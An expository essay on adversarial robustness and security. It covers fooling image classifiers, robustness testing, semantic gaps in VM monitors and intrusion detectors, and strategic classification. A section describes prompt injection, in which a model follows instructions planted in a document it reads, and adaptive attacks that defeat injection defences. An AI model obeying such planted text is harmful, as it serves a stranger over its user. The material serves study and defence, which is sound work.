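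For their best evidence, they altered photographs so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on those photographs with the wrong labels. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network labelled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. It must have learned from the faint patterns, so they must carry real information. In related work at Carnegie Mellon University, Haohan Wang and colleagues found that filtering fine detail out of pictures made networks less accurate.

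High-dimensional geometry provides another explanation. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) summarises a theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that, when inputs have many dimensions, any classifier, including a person, that sometimes errs on randomly corrupted inputs must also have adversarial examples.

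The dog photograph shows why. It is 150 from the boundary in a straight line. Random noise with a standard deviation of 64 levels per pixel, enough to cover the picture in grain, typically shifts the total by 6.4 and pushes the picture across the boundary about one time in a hundred. The classifier is therefore about 99 percent accurate on the noisy pictures, even though the noise has a length of about 6,400, over forty times the distance to the nearest error. To withstand a coordinated change of 8 levels per pixel, the classifier would have to err on fewer than one in 10³⁵ of the noisy pictures. The boundary here is flat, but for a boundary of any shape, if 1 percent of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within about 150 of an error.

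This argument explains why errors are close by once a classifier makes any. It doesn't prove that every classifier must make them, and the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest that some rule could avoid them on the standard datasets. It also doesn't explain why a network's nearest errors look so odd to people. Fragile features help explain that, since they would make the network sensitive to changes that people hardly notice. The two explanations are compatible, and I see no evidence that forces a choice between them.

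*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) compares inputs by whether people can tell them apart, rather than by pixel distance. Two inputs are Doppelgängers, or look-alikes, if a person in a given context can't distinguish them. One example is a pair of cat pictures that look the same to most people but that a network labels "tabby" and "Persian". Many standard adversarial examples don't meet this definition because people can see the speckle the attack added, even though they still see the same animal.

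Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if some classifier can use all its labels without separating two look-alikes. Classifying patches by brightness is not well defined if people notice a difference only when it exceeds a fixed percentage. A chain of look-alikes then connects the darkest patch to the brightest, so any classifier that uses two labels must separate some look-alikes, by the chain argument about margins.

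When the problem is well defined, a very accurate classifier that still makes errors is what Kamberov calls hypersensitive, meaning that every input it gets wrong has a look-alike that it gets right. Suppose there are two classes, each with half of all inputs, and every input together with its look-alikes makes up at least 0.1 percent of all inputs, and so at least 0.2 percent of its class. A classifier that labels more than 99.8 percent of each class correctly gets less than 0.2 percent of each class wrong, so it cannot mislabel an input and all of its look-alikes. In general, let *k* be the largest ratio, over all inputs, between the probability of an input's class and the probability of its set of look-alikes. If *k* is finite, every classifier that labels more than 1 − 1/*k* of each class correctly is hypersensitive, unless it makes no errors. Making such a classifier more robust to look-alikes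 and making it more accurate are the same task, with no trade-off between them.

The condition is very hard to meet for photographs. The look-alikes of one holiday snapshot might make up a billionth of its class or much less, and the classifier would then have to make fewer than one error in a billion. Kamberov's paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate *k* for any real collection. The result seems more likely to apply to narrow domains with few distinguishable inputs, such as readings from a dial.

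### Whether altered images also sway people

If the faint patterns carry real information, people might respond to them too. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in several experiments. In the first, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the pictures by up to 32 levels to push an ensemble of networks towards the wrong label. As a control, they used the same alterations turned upside down, which have little effect on networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright alterations. But changes of 32 levels are large, and they may have caused the errors just by hiding useful parts of the picture.

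The later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit. In one of them, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side. For example, they might see an omelette altered towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other, and have to choose the more cat-like or the more truck-like. People typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Even so, with changes of only 2 levels they picked the version altered towards the category in the question 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A network that was not used to make the pictures picked it 85.3 percent of the time. Across all sizes of change, people's preference was about 5 to 7 points above chance.

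The effect is reliable but small, and it appears only when the main content of the picture doesn't determine the answer. People made few errors when asked simply to name what was in an altered picture, even at 16 levels. So a staff member who looks at the picture is still a good check on a classifier that someone has attacked this way. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle statistics of natural images, which fits the idea of fragile but informative features. They did not test whether such changes could make a face look more trustworthy.

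Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other design details. The pictures in that debate were mostly conspicuous patterns or heavily altered images, and people could often guess from a colour or a shape. The side-by-side design removes much of that problem, because the same two pictures get different answers when the question changes. I take the later result as evidence of a faint shared sensitivity, though I wouldn't read much more into it given the earlier findings.

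### Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

A test starts with *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Testers need to compare this with the clean accuracy of an undefended classifier on the same task, because a defence that lowers accuracy by 2 points calls for a different decision than one that lowers it by 10.

The next measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. The figure can't be interpreted without that limit. The tester should give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and its defences, and should design a new attack for each system being compared. If a defence uses randomness, the attacker has to average over many runs to find out which changes help.

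A test should also combine attacks input by input. Suppose one attack flips 30 pictures out of 100 and another flips a different 30. Accuracy is 70 percent under each attack alone, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60 pictures, so the robust accuracy is 40 percent. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this when testing models that answer questions about pictures. It attacks each model separately and keeps the worst score for every example. AutoAttack, the most widely used test for image classifiers, likewise combines four attack methods.

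### How a weak attack makes a defence look sound

The linear dog classifier would pass several plausible tests. Random changes of 2 levels barely move its total from 15, and no change to a single pixel can flip its answer. A tester who ran only these tests would report perfect robustness for a picture whose margin is 1.5 levels.

The designer could also make the program look safer without moving the boundary. Suppose it reports only "dog" or "cat", not the total. For almost any picture, small changes now leave the output the same, so an attack that relies on measuring how the output responds can't find which way to change the pixels, and it fails. The change of 2 levels per pixel still flips the label. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident, for instance when a defence adds a step that rounds or scrambles the picture.

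Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports an undefended network with an accuracy of 76.66 percent on clean pictures, 74.93 percent under an attack that may change only one pixel, and 0 under two of the stronger attacks. The spread is narrower for defended models but still large. One model in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) scores 86.36 percent on clean pictures, 60.44 under the mildest attack and 48.10 under the harshest test. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-examined more than 50 published defences and found that the claimed robustness of most was more than 10 points too high.

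Defense-GAN had a similar history. It used a generative network to rebuild each picture without the fine noise typical of attacks. It was hard to fool until another team warped the pictures on a larger scale, and the rebuilding did not remove the warping.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that randomly transforming each picture before an undefended model reads it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust training. But their attacker knew the model and did not know about the transformations. The defense is useful against attackers who can't find out about the transformations, but how well it would work against attackers who do remains an open question.

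Some checks can expose a weak attack. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tried attacks that use only the model's output scores, attacks prepared on a different model, and attacks of increasing strength. If a cruder attack succeeds more often than a supposedly stronger one, the stronger one is probably not working properly. Accuracy should also collapse as the permitted change grows, because an attacker who can change the whole image can always fool the classifier.

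### Certified radius

Failed attacks can't prove that a classifier is robust, since a better attack might succeed. A *certified radius* is a distance from an input within which a proof rules out any change of label. *Randomized smoothing* is one of the main ways to find this radius for large networks.

The method replaces the classifier's single prediction with a vote. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, labels them all with the original classifier and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can shift by only a limited amount.

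For example, put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and use bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The classifier labels 940 of 1,000 noisy copies "dog". Allowing for luck in the sample, the tester can be more than 99.9 percent confident that the true share is at least 90 percent. The worst case is a flat boundary between "dog" and everything else. With a flat boundary, a 90 percent share means that the picture lies 1.28 standard deviations inside it, because 90 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The certified radius is therefore

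0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

No change with a straight-line length below 0.32 can bring the share for "dog" under one half. This reverses the earlier noise calculation by using the error rate under noise to find how near the boundary could be.

The radius is about 82 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, so it covers a change of 81 levels to one pixel. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, though, it allows only 0.8 of a level each, so this certificate doesn't rule out an attack that changes every pixel by one level. More votes help only a little. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would be about 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale. More noise can increase it further, but the classifier then has to recognise dogs in noisier pictures, and clean accuracy usually falls.

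The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. It can hold even when the label is wrong, so testers should report the share of inputs that are both correctly labeled and certified at a given radius.

### Shadows, wet roads and other natural changes

Many changes to a picture alter its pixels a lot without changing its meaning. When a cloud passes over the sun, nearly every value in a photograph of the scene changes by more than 8 levels. Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models*, found that slightly adjusting a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation or hue could change a network's output more than swapping in a different picture from the same category.

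A simple way to test a classifier for such jumps is to apply standard distortions, such as blur and noise, to its input images at several strengths. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists results on ImageNet-C, a collection of distorted photographs. The error rate of the best model it lists rises from 6.4 percent at the mildest of five strengths to 39.3 percent at the harshest.

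Averages like these can miss rare combinations that do much more damage, but a tester can also search for those. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, studied software that maps lane lines and road edges from a car's cameras. They used an image generator trained on driving scenes to look for shadows, wet surfaces and road textures that would mislead the software while the road's layout stayed the same. The worst scenes hid 57.7 percent of the road boundaries that the software otherwise detected, compared with 72 percent for a pixel attack. The generated scenes could also make the software detect boundaries that weren't there, which the pixel attack could not do.

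Three defences that clean up the picture before detection restored between 54 and 81 percent of the detections lost to pixel noise, but only 19 to 36 percent of those lost to natural-looking changes (shadows and wet roads). These defences are designed to remove fine, unnatural detail, which shadows don't contain. So a defence that scores well against pixel attacks still needs to be tested on natural changes.

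These are the worst scenes that a search with full access to the software could find, so they don't show how often such scenes occur on real roads. Two AI models judged 80 to 84 percent of them realistic, compared with at least 96 percent of real photographs. But Wang and colleagues also found the same kinds of failure in unaltered driving footage. When they chalked rough outlines of some of the patterns on a closed road, the software made the predicted mistakes.

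### The best robust accuracy so far

Most of the strongest image classifiers use *adversarial training*, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 such models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them all with AutoAttack. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the most robust model labelled correctly in each of four tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

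| Test and permitted change | Best ordinary model, clean pictures | Most robust model, clean pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

This is a big improvement on undefended networks. The accuracy of Wu and colleagues' ordinary network fell from 73.42 percent to 0.49 percent under an attack of 8 levels. Still, changes of 4 levels or less make the best ImageNet model misclassify one picture in six, in addition to the one in five it gets wrong without an attack. Its clean accuracy is also 12 points lower than that of the best ordinary model, partly because the two models have different designs. When Bunzel matched each ImageNet model with an ordinary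 one of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 8.5 points. Ilyas's explanation predicts some loss of accuracy, because adversarial training makes a model ignore faint patterns that would have helped it.

All four leaders in the table date from 2024. Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63 percent on CIFAR-10 in September 2026, using a design based on coupled oscillators and no adversarial training. That is slightly above the leaderboard's 75.3, but their model is randomized and needs a different version of AutoAttack, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The best earlier result they cite under that version was 71.29 percent.

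Researchers usually test models that read images and text by checking whether they can still answer questions about an altered picture. The highest scores I found are from *Double Visual Defense* (2025). On VQAv2, a standard question set, its model scored 74.8 percent with clean pictures, 59.6 percent under attack, and 41.1 percent under a stronger attack. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reached 49.28 percent under attack on the same set, compared with 31.92 percent for an earlier method. The attacks differ between the papers, so the scores can't be compared directly. The scores also come from research models in the open LLaVA family, and may not carry over to the much larger commercial systems in use at the end of 2026.

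Malik and colleagues studied what makes such models more robust. They replaced the image component with one adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned images, then trained the whole model together. This raised accuracy on questions about pictures under strong attack by an average of 11.7 percent over earlier defences. Applying adversarial training directly to an ordinary model made it worse on both clean and altered pictures. Anyone building a robust system of this kind should therefore choose the image component first.

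### When the label should have changed

A classifier that labeled every image "dog" would have no adversarial examples. Less extreme versions of this fault, where the label stays the same despite a change in meaning, are common, and the tests above don't check for them. In the linear example, raising equal numbers of positive and negative pixels by the same amount leaves the total at 15. Such changes could turn the dog into a teapot without changing the label.

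Wu and colleagues found that real networks do something similar. They shifted the colour layers of photographs apart, scrambled the pixels in the middle, or cut the pictures into blocks and shuffled them. Networks could still label many pictures that people could no longer understand, presumably by using texture and background. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that completely different images can lead a network to the same prediction, and that adversarial training seems to make this worse.

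Robust training is safe only if the permitted changes do not alter the state the classifier is meant to detect. Suppose the review site trains its classifier to keep the same label whenever any one record in an account's history changes. The classifier will resist a faker who adds a harmless record, but it will also ignore a single record that shows a payment from a seller.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust image classifiers have the same category boundaries as people. For each pair among four of the best classifiers, they generated pictures on which the two confidently disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures. On the pictures generated from its disagreements with other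 classifiers, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

The classifiers' figures understate how well they match people. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so their average agreement has to be 50 percent. The experiment does show that people largely agreed about these pictures and that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people's answers than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no role in making the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures were still unusual, so the difference on everyday photographs is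 probably smaller.

To test for this fault, a builder needs pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different correct labels, like the pairs in *SameFact* where one added fact makes an action unsafe. The builder then counts how often the classifier labels both inputs in a pair correctly. For the review site, one input might be a genuine account and the other the same account with one payment from a seller added to its history.

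## Finding where two programs read the same data differently

A classifier can pass all these tests and still fail because of the program that supplies its cues. Most systems pass data through several programs, each with its own rules for interpreting it. Security engineers call the resulting mismatch a "semantic gap." These gaps are hard to spot because the system can do the wrong thing even when every program follows its own rules correctly.

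### Reading a virtual machine from outside

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. It runs its own operating system, the guest, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. An intruder who takes over the kernel, the core of the guest, can switch off any security software running there or change what it reports. So engineers put a monitor outside the guest, usually in the hypervisor, which has less code to attack. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, gives figures of half a million lines of code and 24 reported vulnerabilities for the Xen hypervisor, against 12 million lines and 903 vulnerabilities for the Linux kernel.

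From outside, the monitor can read only the processor's registers and the bytes in memory, and it has to work out from these which programs are running and which files are open. The bytes 109, 97, 105 and 108 spell "mail" if they are text, but on most processors they stand for 1,818,845,549 if they are a whole number, and nothing in the bytes determines which reading is right.

Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, describe a monitor for protected virtual machines on Arm processors. It lists the running processes in five steps:

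1. It reads a register that holds the address of the guest's page tables, which translate the addresses the guest uses into places in memory.
2. It follows those tables, which are four levels deep, to find any address that the guest's kernel uses.
3. It reads a second register, which points to the kernel's record of the process now running.
4. It follows a link from that record to the next one, and continues until it returns to the start.
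5. In each record it reads the bytes at certain known positions as the process's number and name.

Qu and colleagues tested this on Diamorphine, a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity). Diamorphine intercepts the call that process-listing tools rely on, so the guest's own list left out the hidden process, but RealmEye's list included it. On a clean guest, the two lists matched exactly.

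The later steps rely heavily on assumptions about the guest. Step 5 works only if the positions are right for this version of the kernel. A new version of Linux comes out every two or three months and may move them, and an attacker who controls the kernel's code could swap two fields. Step 4 works only if every process is in the list. Linux keeps one list for displaying processes and a separate tree for scheduling them, so a rootkit can remove a process from the list while it keeps running. Diamorphine doesn't do this, so the test doesn't show whether RealmEye would catch a rootkit that did. Qu and colleagues say that their results don't depend on the guest's operating system. The results don't depend on the guest's reporting functions, but they do depend on records in memory that the guest's kernel can change.

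A monitor can look for contradictions instead of relying on one list. For example, if the processor is using page tables that belong to no listed process, something is hidden. Jain and colleagues also describe a way to find fields that an intruder can't safely alter. Researchers change one field of a record at a time on a test machine. If the change crashes the kernel, that field is a good cue, because the intruder also needs a working kernel.

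The gaps between scans also give intruders an opening. One system in the survey took 50 milliseconds to scan memory and scanned every five seconds, which reduced speed by about 1 percent but gave an intruder nearly five seconds to act and clean up. RealmEye pauses the guest during a scan and can choose its own scan times, so the intruder can't easily prepare. But some misbehaviour doesn't show up in any single scan. For example, if malicious code copies packets straight into the queue for outgoing traffic, the queue doesn't record which process sent them.

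Jain and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of rebuilding processes and files from memory, which they considered largely solved by 2014. The strong semantic gap is the problem of rebuilding them when the guest is actively trying to mislead the monitor, which they considered open. Qu and colleagues' test, with one rootkit that leaves the kernel's list intact, doesn't solve it.

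### Unusual traffic and attacks

Network intrusion detectors have to infer from packets whether someone is attacking. Some learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that such an alarm does not yet identify an attack. The operator still has to find out whether the unusual traffic is an attack, which depends on what someone is trying to do and what the site allows. A large upload at three in the morning could be theft or a new backup schedule. File sharing may be forbidden at a bank and ordinary at a university.

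Sommer and Paxson had other reasons for thinking learning is harder in intrusion detection than in, say, product recommendation. Learning works best with examples of every class, but a detector of unusual traffic has to recognise attacks unlike anything it has seen, and it can do so only if its training data cover everything normal. Traffic varies enormously even within one network. Mistakes have serious consequences, and because attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Good public test data were scarce, and attackers adapt. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for learning, but advised builders to aim at a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and to find out why a detector works before relying on it.

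Training a detector on labelled attacks partly solves this, because it then learns to recognise attacks instead of anything unusual. Such a detector can score almost perfectly on the network it learned from, but Atif and Ali (2026) show in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* that these scores can mean little. They used two public traffic datasets, one from an Australian institution and one from a Canadian one, with equal numbers of harmless and attack connections.

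One cue in the Australian data was time-to-live, a counter that the sending machine sets and that drops by one at each step of a packet's journey. Its value shows roughly which operating system sent the packet and from how far away. The dataset's creators used different machines for the attacks and the harmless traffic, so a detector could score well by recognising the machines. Atif and Ali removed time-to-live and other suspicious cues in stages, trained a decision-tree model on the Australian data and tested it on both networks. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

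| Cues removed | F1 on the same network | Attacks missed on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 96.6% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 98.5% |
| All of these and three connection settings | 0.997 | 12.9% |

The middle column doesn't predict the differences in the last one. Even the 12.9 percent probably makes that set of cues look better than it is, since Atif and Ali chose the set by its results on the Canadian network and then reported its score there. The detector also raised false alarms on 27 percent of the harmless Canadian traffic. A small language model trained on the same cues caught as many attacks but raised false alarms on 78 percent. When trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Australian data, neither model caught more than 4 percent of attacks. Atif and Ali suspect that the models learned to look for heavy traffic, because most of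 the Canadian attacks were floods, but they didn't test this.

Still on the Australian network, the ranking reversed when they simulated evasion by moving each attack's numerical cues part of the way towards the average for harmless traffic. After a 20 percent move, the tree model caught 45 percent of the attacks and the language model about 94 percent. After a 40 percent move, the tree model caught 70 percent, so a tester who tried only the larger change would have missed the worse result. A real attacker might not be able to produce all these altered connections, and the language model's figures come from a single training run.

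Malware detectors had a similar problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020) found that most of the features they used described a program's form rather than its behaviour. Researchers had often chosen training examples that several existing detectors already classified the same way. A detector trained on these will mostly reproduce the old detectors' rules, so attackers can evade it in the same ways.

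Some newer detectors use a language model and retrieved documents to analyze traffic. They could in principle take a site's rules into account, which is what Sommer and Paxson found missing. But a detector that reads text can also follow instructions in it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) is about protecting such detectors.

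### A string that becomes a command

Programs had trouble separating text from instructions long before language models existed. Suppose visitors at a reception desk type their names into a form. The form puts the word PRINT in front of the name and sends the result to a badge printer, which treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next. If a visitor types "Ana; BEEP", the form stores all nine characters as a name, but the printer prints a badge for Ana and then beeps.

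Both programs followed their own rules. The form allows semicolons in names, and the printer treats them as separators. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) cites a 2006 analysis by Su and Wassermann that describes command injection as what happens when an application handles some input as characters and a later program handles the same input as a command. A beep is harmless, but the printer would also run any other command it accepts if one appeared in a name.

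The form could refuse names with semicolons, which works if the semicolon is the only character with a special meaning to the printer. A better solution is to send the name's length first, as in "PRINT 9 Ana; BEEP", and have the printer treat the next nine characters as text whatever they are, so that no name can become a command. Databases offer a similar protection by accepting the command and the user's values separately.

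### Instructions and documents in one stream

A language model usually receives its instructions and the documents it should work on as one sequence of text. If a user asks it to summarise a recipe that contains the line "reply only in French", it may write the summary in French. This is *prompt injection*, and the length trick doesn't solve it. The program around the model can track exactly where the recipe begins and ends, but the model has learned how to treat the text inside only from examples, and no rule makes it treat that text as data.

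A model should sometimes follow instructions it finds in a document, as when a user says "do the things on my shopping list". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a finer policy requires recognising new instructions inside the data and then deciding which to follow. That decision depends on what the user wants, which brings back the semantic gap in its original sense.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a model of the usual design can't guarantee separation. It first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and "write" gets the same list whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's web page. Suppose someone has to guess from the model's internal numbers which of the two sources a piece of text came from, when both are equally common. The lowest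 possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *d*),

where *d* measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. With *d* at 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1 percent of the time.

For single words, the overlap is certain. Deeper in the model, though, the numbers also reflect a word's position and surroundings, which can reveal a lot about its source. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that some overlap remains there. They also argue that training can't guarantee that the model will treat all encodings of a request alike, because training covers finitely many examples and the same request can be encoded in endless ways. This shows that a guarantee is missing, but not how often a particular model will fail. The result also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation, for example by blocking untrusted text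 from the computation that authorises actions, or by leaving authorisation to an outside program.

The evidence on actual designs depends on how strictly they separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards markers around documents, role labels and written warnings as useful habits that don't create a hard boundary. StruQ, a stronger design, reserves special markers for the developer and trains the model to follow only the text in the instruction channel. *ResumeShield* (2026) calls this kind of training the strongest evidence available that separate channels work. But it requires access to the model's training, and *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that people who use a closed model through a company's interface may not have that access.

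Models trained to keep instructions and data apart have done badly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed new attacks for each of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including models trained this way. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of these defences had found success rates near zero. As with image classifiers, those tests had used attacks that were too weak.

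Enforced separation gives better guarantees but makes the system somewhat less useful. In CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any documents. A second model reads the documents but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks that origin against a policy before every action. With these protections, the system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The guarantee depends on how well someone writes the policy.

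Even if an assistant perfectly separates instructions from data, false data can still mislead it. Suppose a user asks it to send a report to the address in a note, and someone has changed the address. The assistant follows only the user's instructions and still sends the report to the wrong person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that bad data can affect what an agent does through the values the agent passes to its tools. A builder therefore has to treat the address as a cue that could be fake.

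### A procedure for finding disagreements

Kim and colleagues offer a way to look for such problems before anyone exploits them. They studied 75 publicly reported security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which data passed a check that worked properly, but the receiving system then relied on something the check had not established. They sorted these unchecked assumptions into four kinds, and most incidents involved more than one.

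| Kind of gap | What the check established | What could still be false | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The password, key or token is valid | The right person is using it | 64 |
| Spatial | The address is well formed | It leads where the receiver intended | 62 |
| Interpretation | The data have the expected format | They will cause only the expected behaviour | 59 |
| Temporal | The claim was true when checked | It is still true when used | 40 |

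The counts describe incidents that became public in enough detail to analyse, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind is. They are more useful as a checklist. Adapted slightly, the procedure goes like this:

1. List every point where data pass between programs or organisations with different owners, permissions or rules.
2. At each point, write down what the sender means by the data, what the receiver checks, and what a successful check establishes.
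3. Write down what the receiver does next, and what has to be true for that to be safe.
4. Compare the two for each of the four kinds of gap. Anything the receiver needs and the check doesn't establish is a disagreement.
5. Trace each disagreement back to the point where it first arises, and put the control there if possible.

Suppose the review site accepts signed messages from a shop saying that an account made a "verified purchase". The signature establishes that the shop sent the message and nobody altered it. The shop means that someone paid for an order, but the site takes it to mean that the reviewer is an ordinary customer, and gives the review extra weight. Writing the two meanings side by side makes the difference clear. Better signatures would not help the site find out whether the seller refunded the reviewer privately, whether someone else is using the account, or whether the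 reviewer returned the product the next day.

Kim and colleagues examine the attack on SolarWinds. Updates to the company's network-monitoring software from March to June 2020 contained a hidden back door, and about 18,000 organisations installed them. The attackers had got into the system that builds the software and swapped source files just before compilation, so the finished program received a genuine SolarWinds signature. The signing system signed the file because it had come out of the build, but customers took the signature to mean that the file did what SolarWinds had written it to do.

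Step 5 matters in this case because the disagreement arose where the build system handed over the finished program, although it affected customers. If customers had checked the signature again, they would only have confirmed the same limited fact. An independent rebuild from the intended source would have produced a different file and exposed the swap at the handover. A rebuild would not have helped if the attackers had changed the stored source itself. The program's later connections to the attackers' servers were a separate disagreement, because valid network traffic can go to the wrong place. They needed their own control, such as a list of permitted destinations.

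Kim and colleagues applied the procedure only after the attack was understood, so nobody knows how many such gaps it would find in a new design. They also acknowledge that two analysts might fill in the list differently. Step 3 is probably the hardest, since design documents often leave out the receiver's assumptions.

### Which disagreements a shared grammar can remove

A formal grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are allowed and how each one divides into parts. If two programs disagree only about that division, as with the badge printer, a grammar can remove the disagreement completely. The grammar must give every allowed string exactly one reading and specify which parts are commands, and both programs must follow it and reject all other strings. If the form and the printer both follow the rule that a number gives the length of the name, they agree on every possible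 name, including untested ones.

Differences in how two programs read the same data are easier to find when the format is simple. If a program can recognise a format with a fixed amount of memory, an algorithm can compare two descriptions of it and either find a string that only one of them accepts or prove that none exists. For context-free grammars, which allow unlimited nesting such as brackets inside brackets, no algorithm can do this in every case. It is often simpler to have both programs use the same parser, the code that divides a string into its parts.

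Other kinds of gap need different controls. If the designer can name the destinations in advance, a list of permitted ones can determine where a connection may go. Checking and using the same unchangeable copy of a file removes the chance that the file will change between the check and the use. Neither control relies on a grammar, and a grammar can't establish who is using a password or whether a seller refunded a reviewer. The site and the shop can read a "verified purchase" message identically even when the review was paid for.

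Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so a shared grammar can't make a language model safe to use on every document. But it can limit what the model passes to other programs. If a model reads a stranger's email to find a meeting date, the next program can reject anything except eight digits that form a valid date. An instruction to delete files won't fit in that field, though the date may still be wrong.

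## Working out who will fake a cue, and how far

A correctly formatted date may still be false, often because somebody gains from the falsehood. On the review site, a seller gains when a paid review passes as genuine. A customer with an honest opinion may pad a thin account history to get a review published. That customer is faking too, because *faking* means changing a cue without changing the state it stands for.

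In the tests of image classifiers, the attacker could change a picture up to a fixed limit. People who fake cues for gain set their own limit, stopping when the burden of a further change would outweigh the benefit of the better label. *Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects behave this way.

### The cheapest disguise

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The spammer knows the weights, finds the changes that would get the message through with the least loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from delivery.

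Suppose a filter blocks messages with totals above 0, and a spammer's message has a total of 6. Adding the word "syntax" lowers the total by 2.5, "seminar" by 2, and "abstract" by 1.8, so adding all three gets the message through. If delivery is worth 20 to the spammer, and each added word reduces that value by 1 because it dilutes the sales pitch, the spammer adds them. If the total were 60, the spammer would need 24 words as effective as "syntax". Those words would take away more value than delivery provides, so the spammer would leave the message unchanged and the filter would block it.

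Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. Each delivered spam message was worth 20 to the simulated spammer. In each version of the test, the spammer could change messages in a different way. The table shows how many spam messages got through an ordinary filter and how many got through one designed to account for disguises.

| What the spammer can do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects disguises |
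|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words, at 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swap words for synonyms, at 1 each | 408 | 164 |

When spammers could add up to 20 words per message, all the spam got past the ordinary filter. The other filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer's easiest disguise would have turned into the message it received. It then counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam. This almost completely cancelled the effect of the added words and let through two legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had blocked.

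These figures are close to a best case for the filter, because it had exact values for the spammer's costs and gains, and the spammer had designed every disguise for the old filter.

### A jury that publishes its rule

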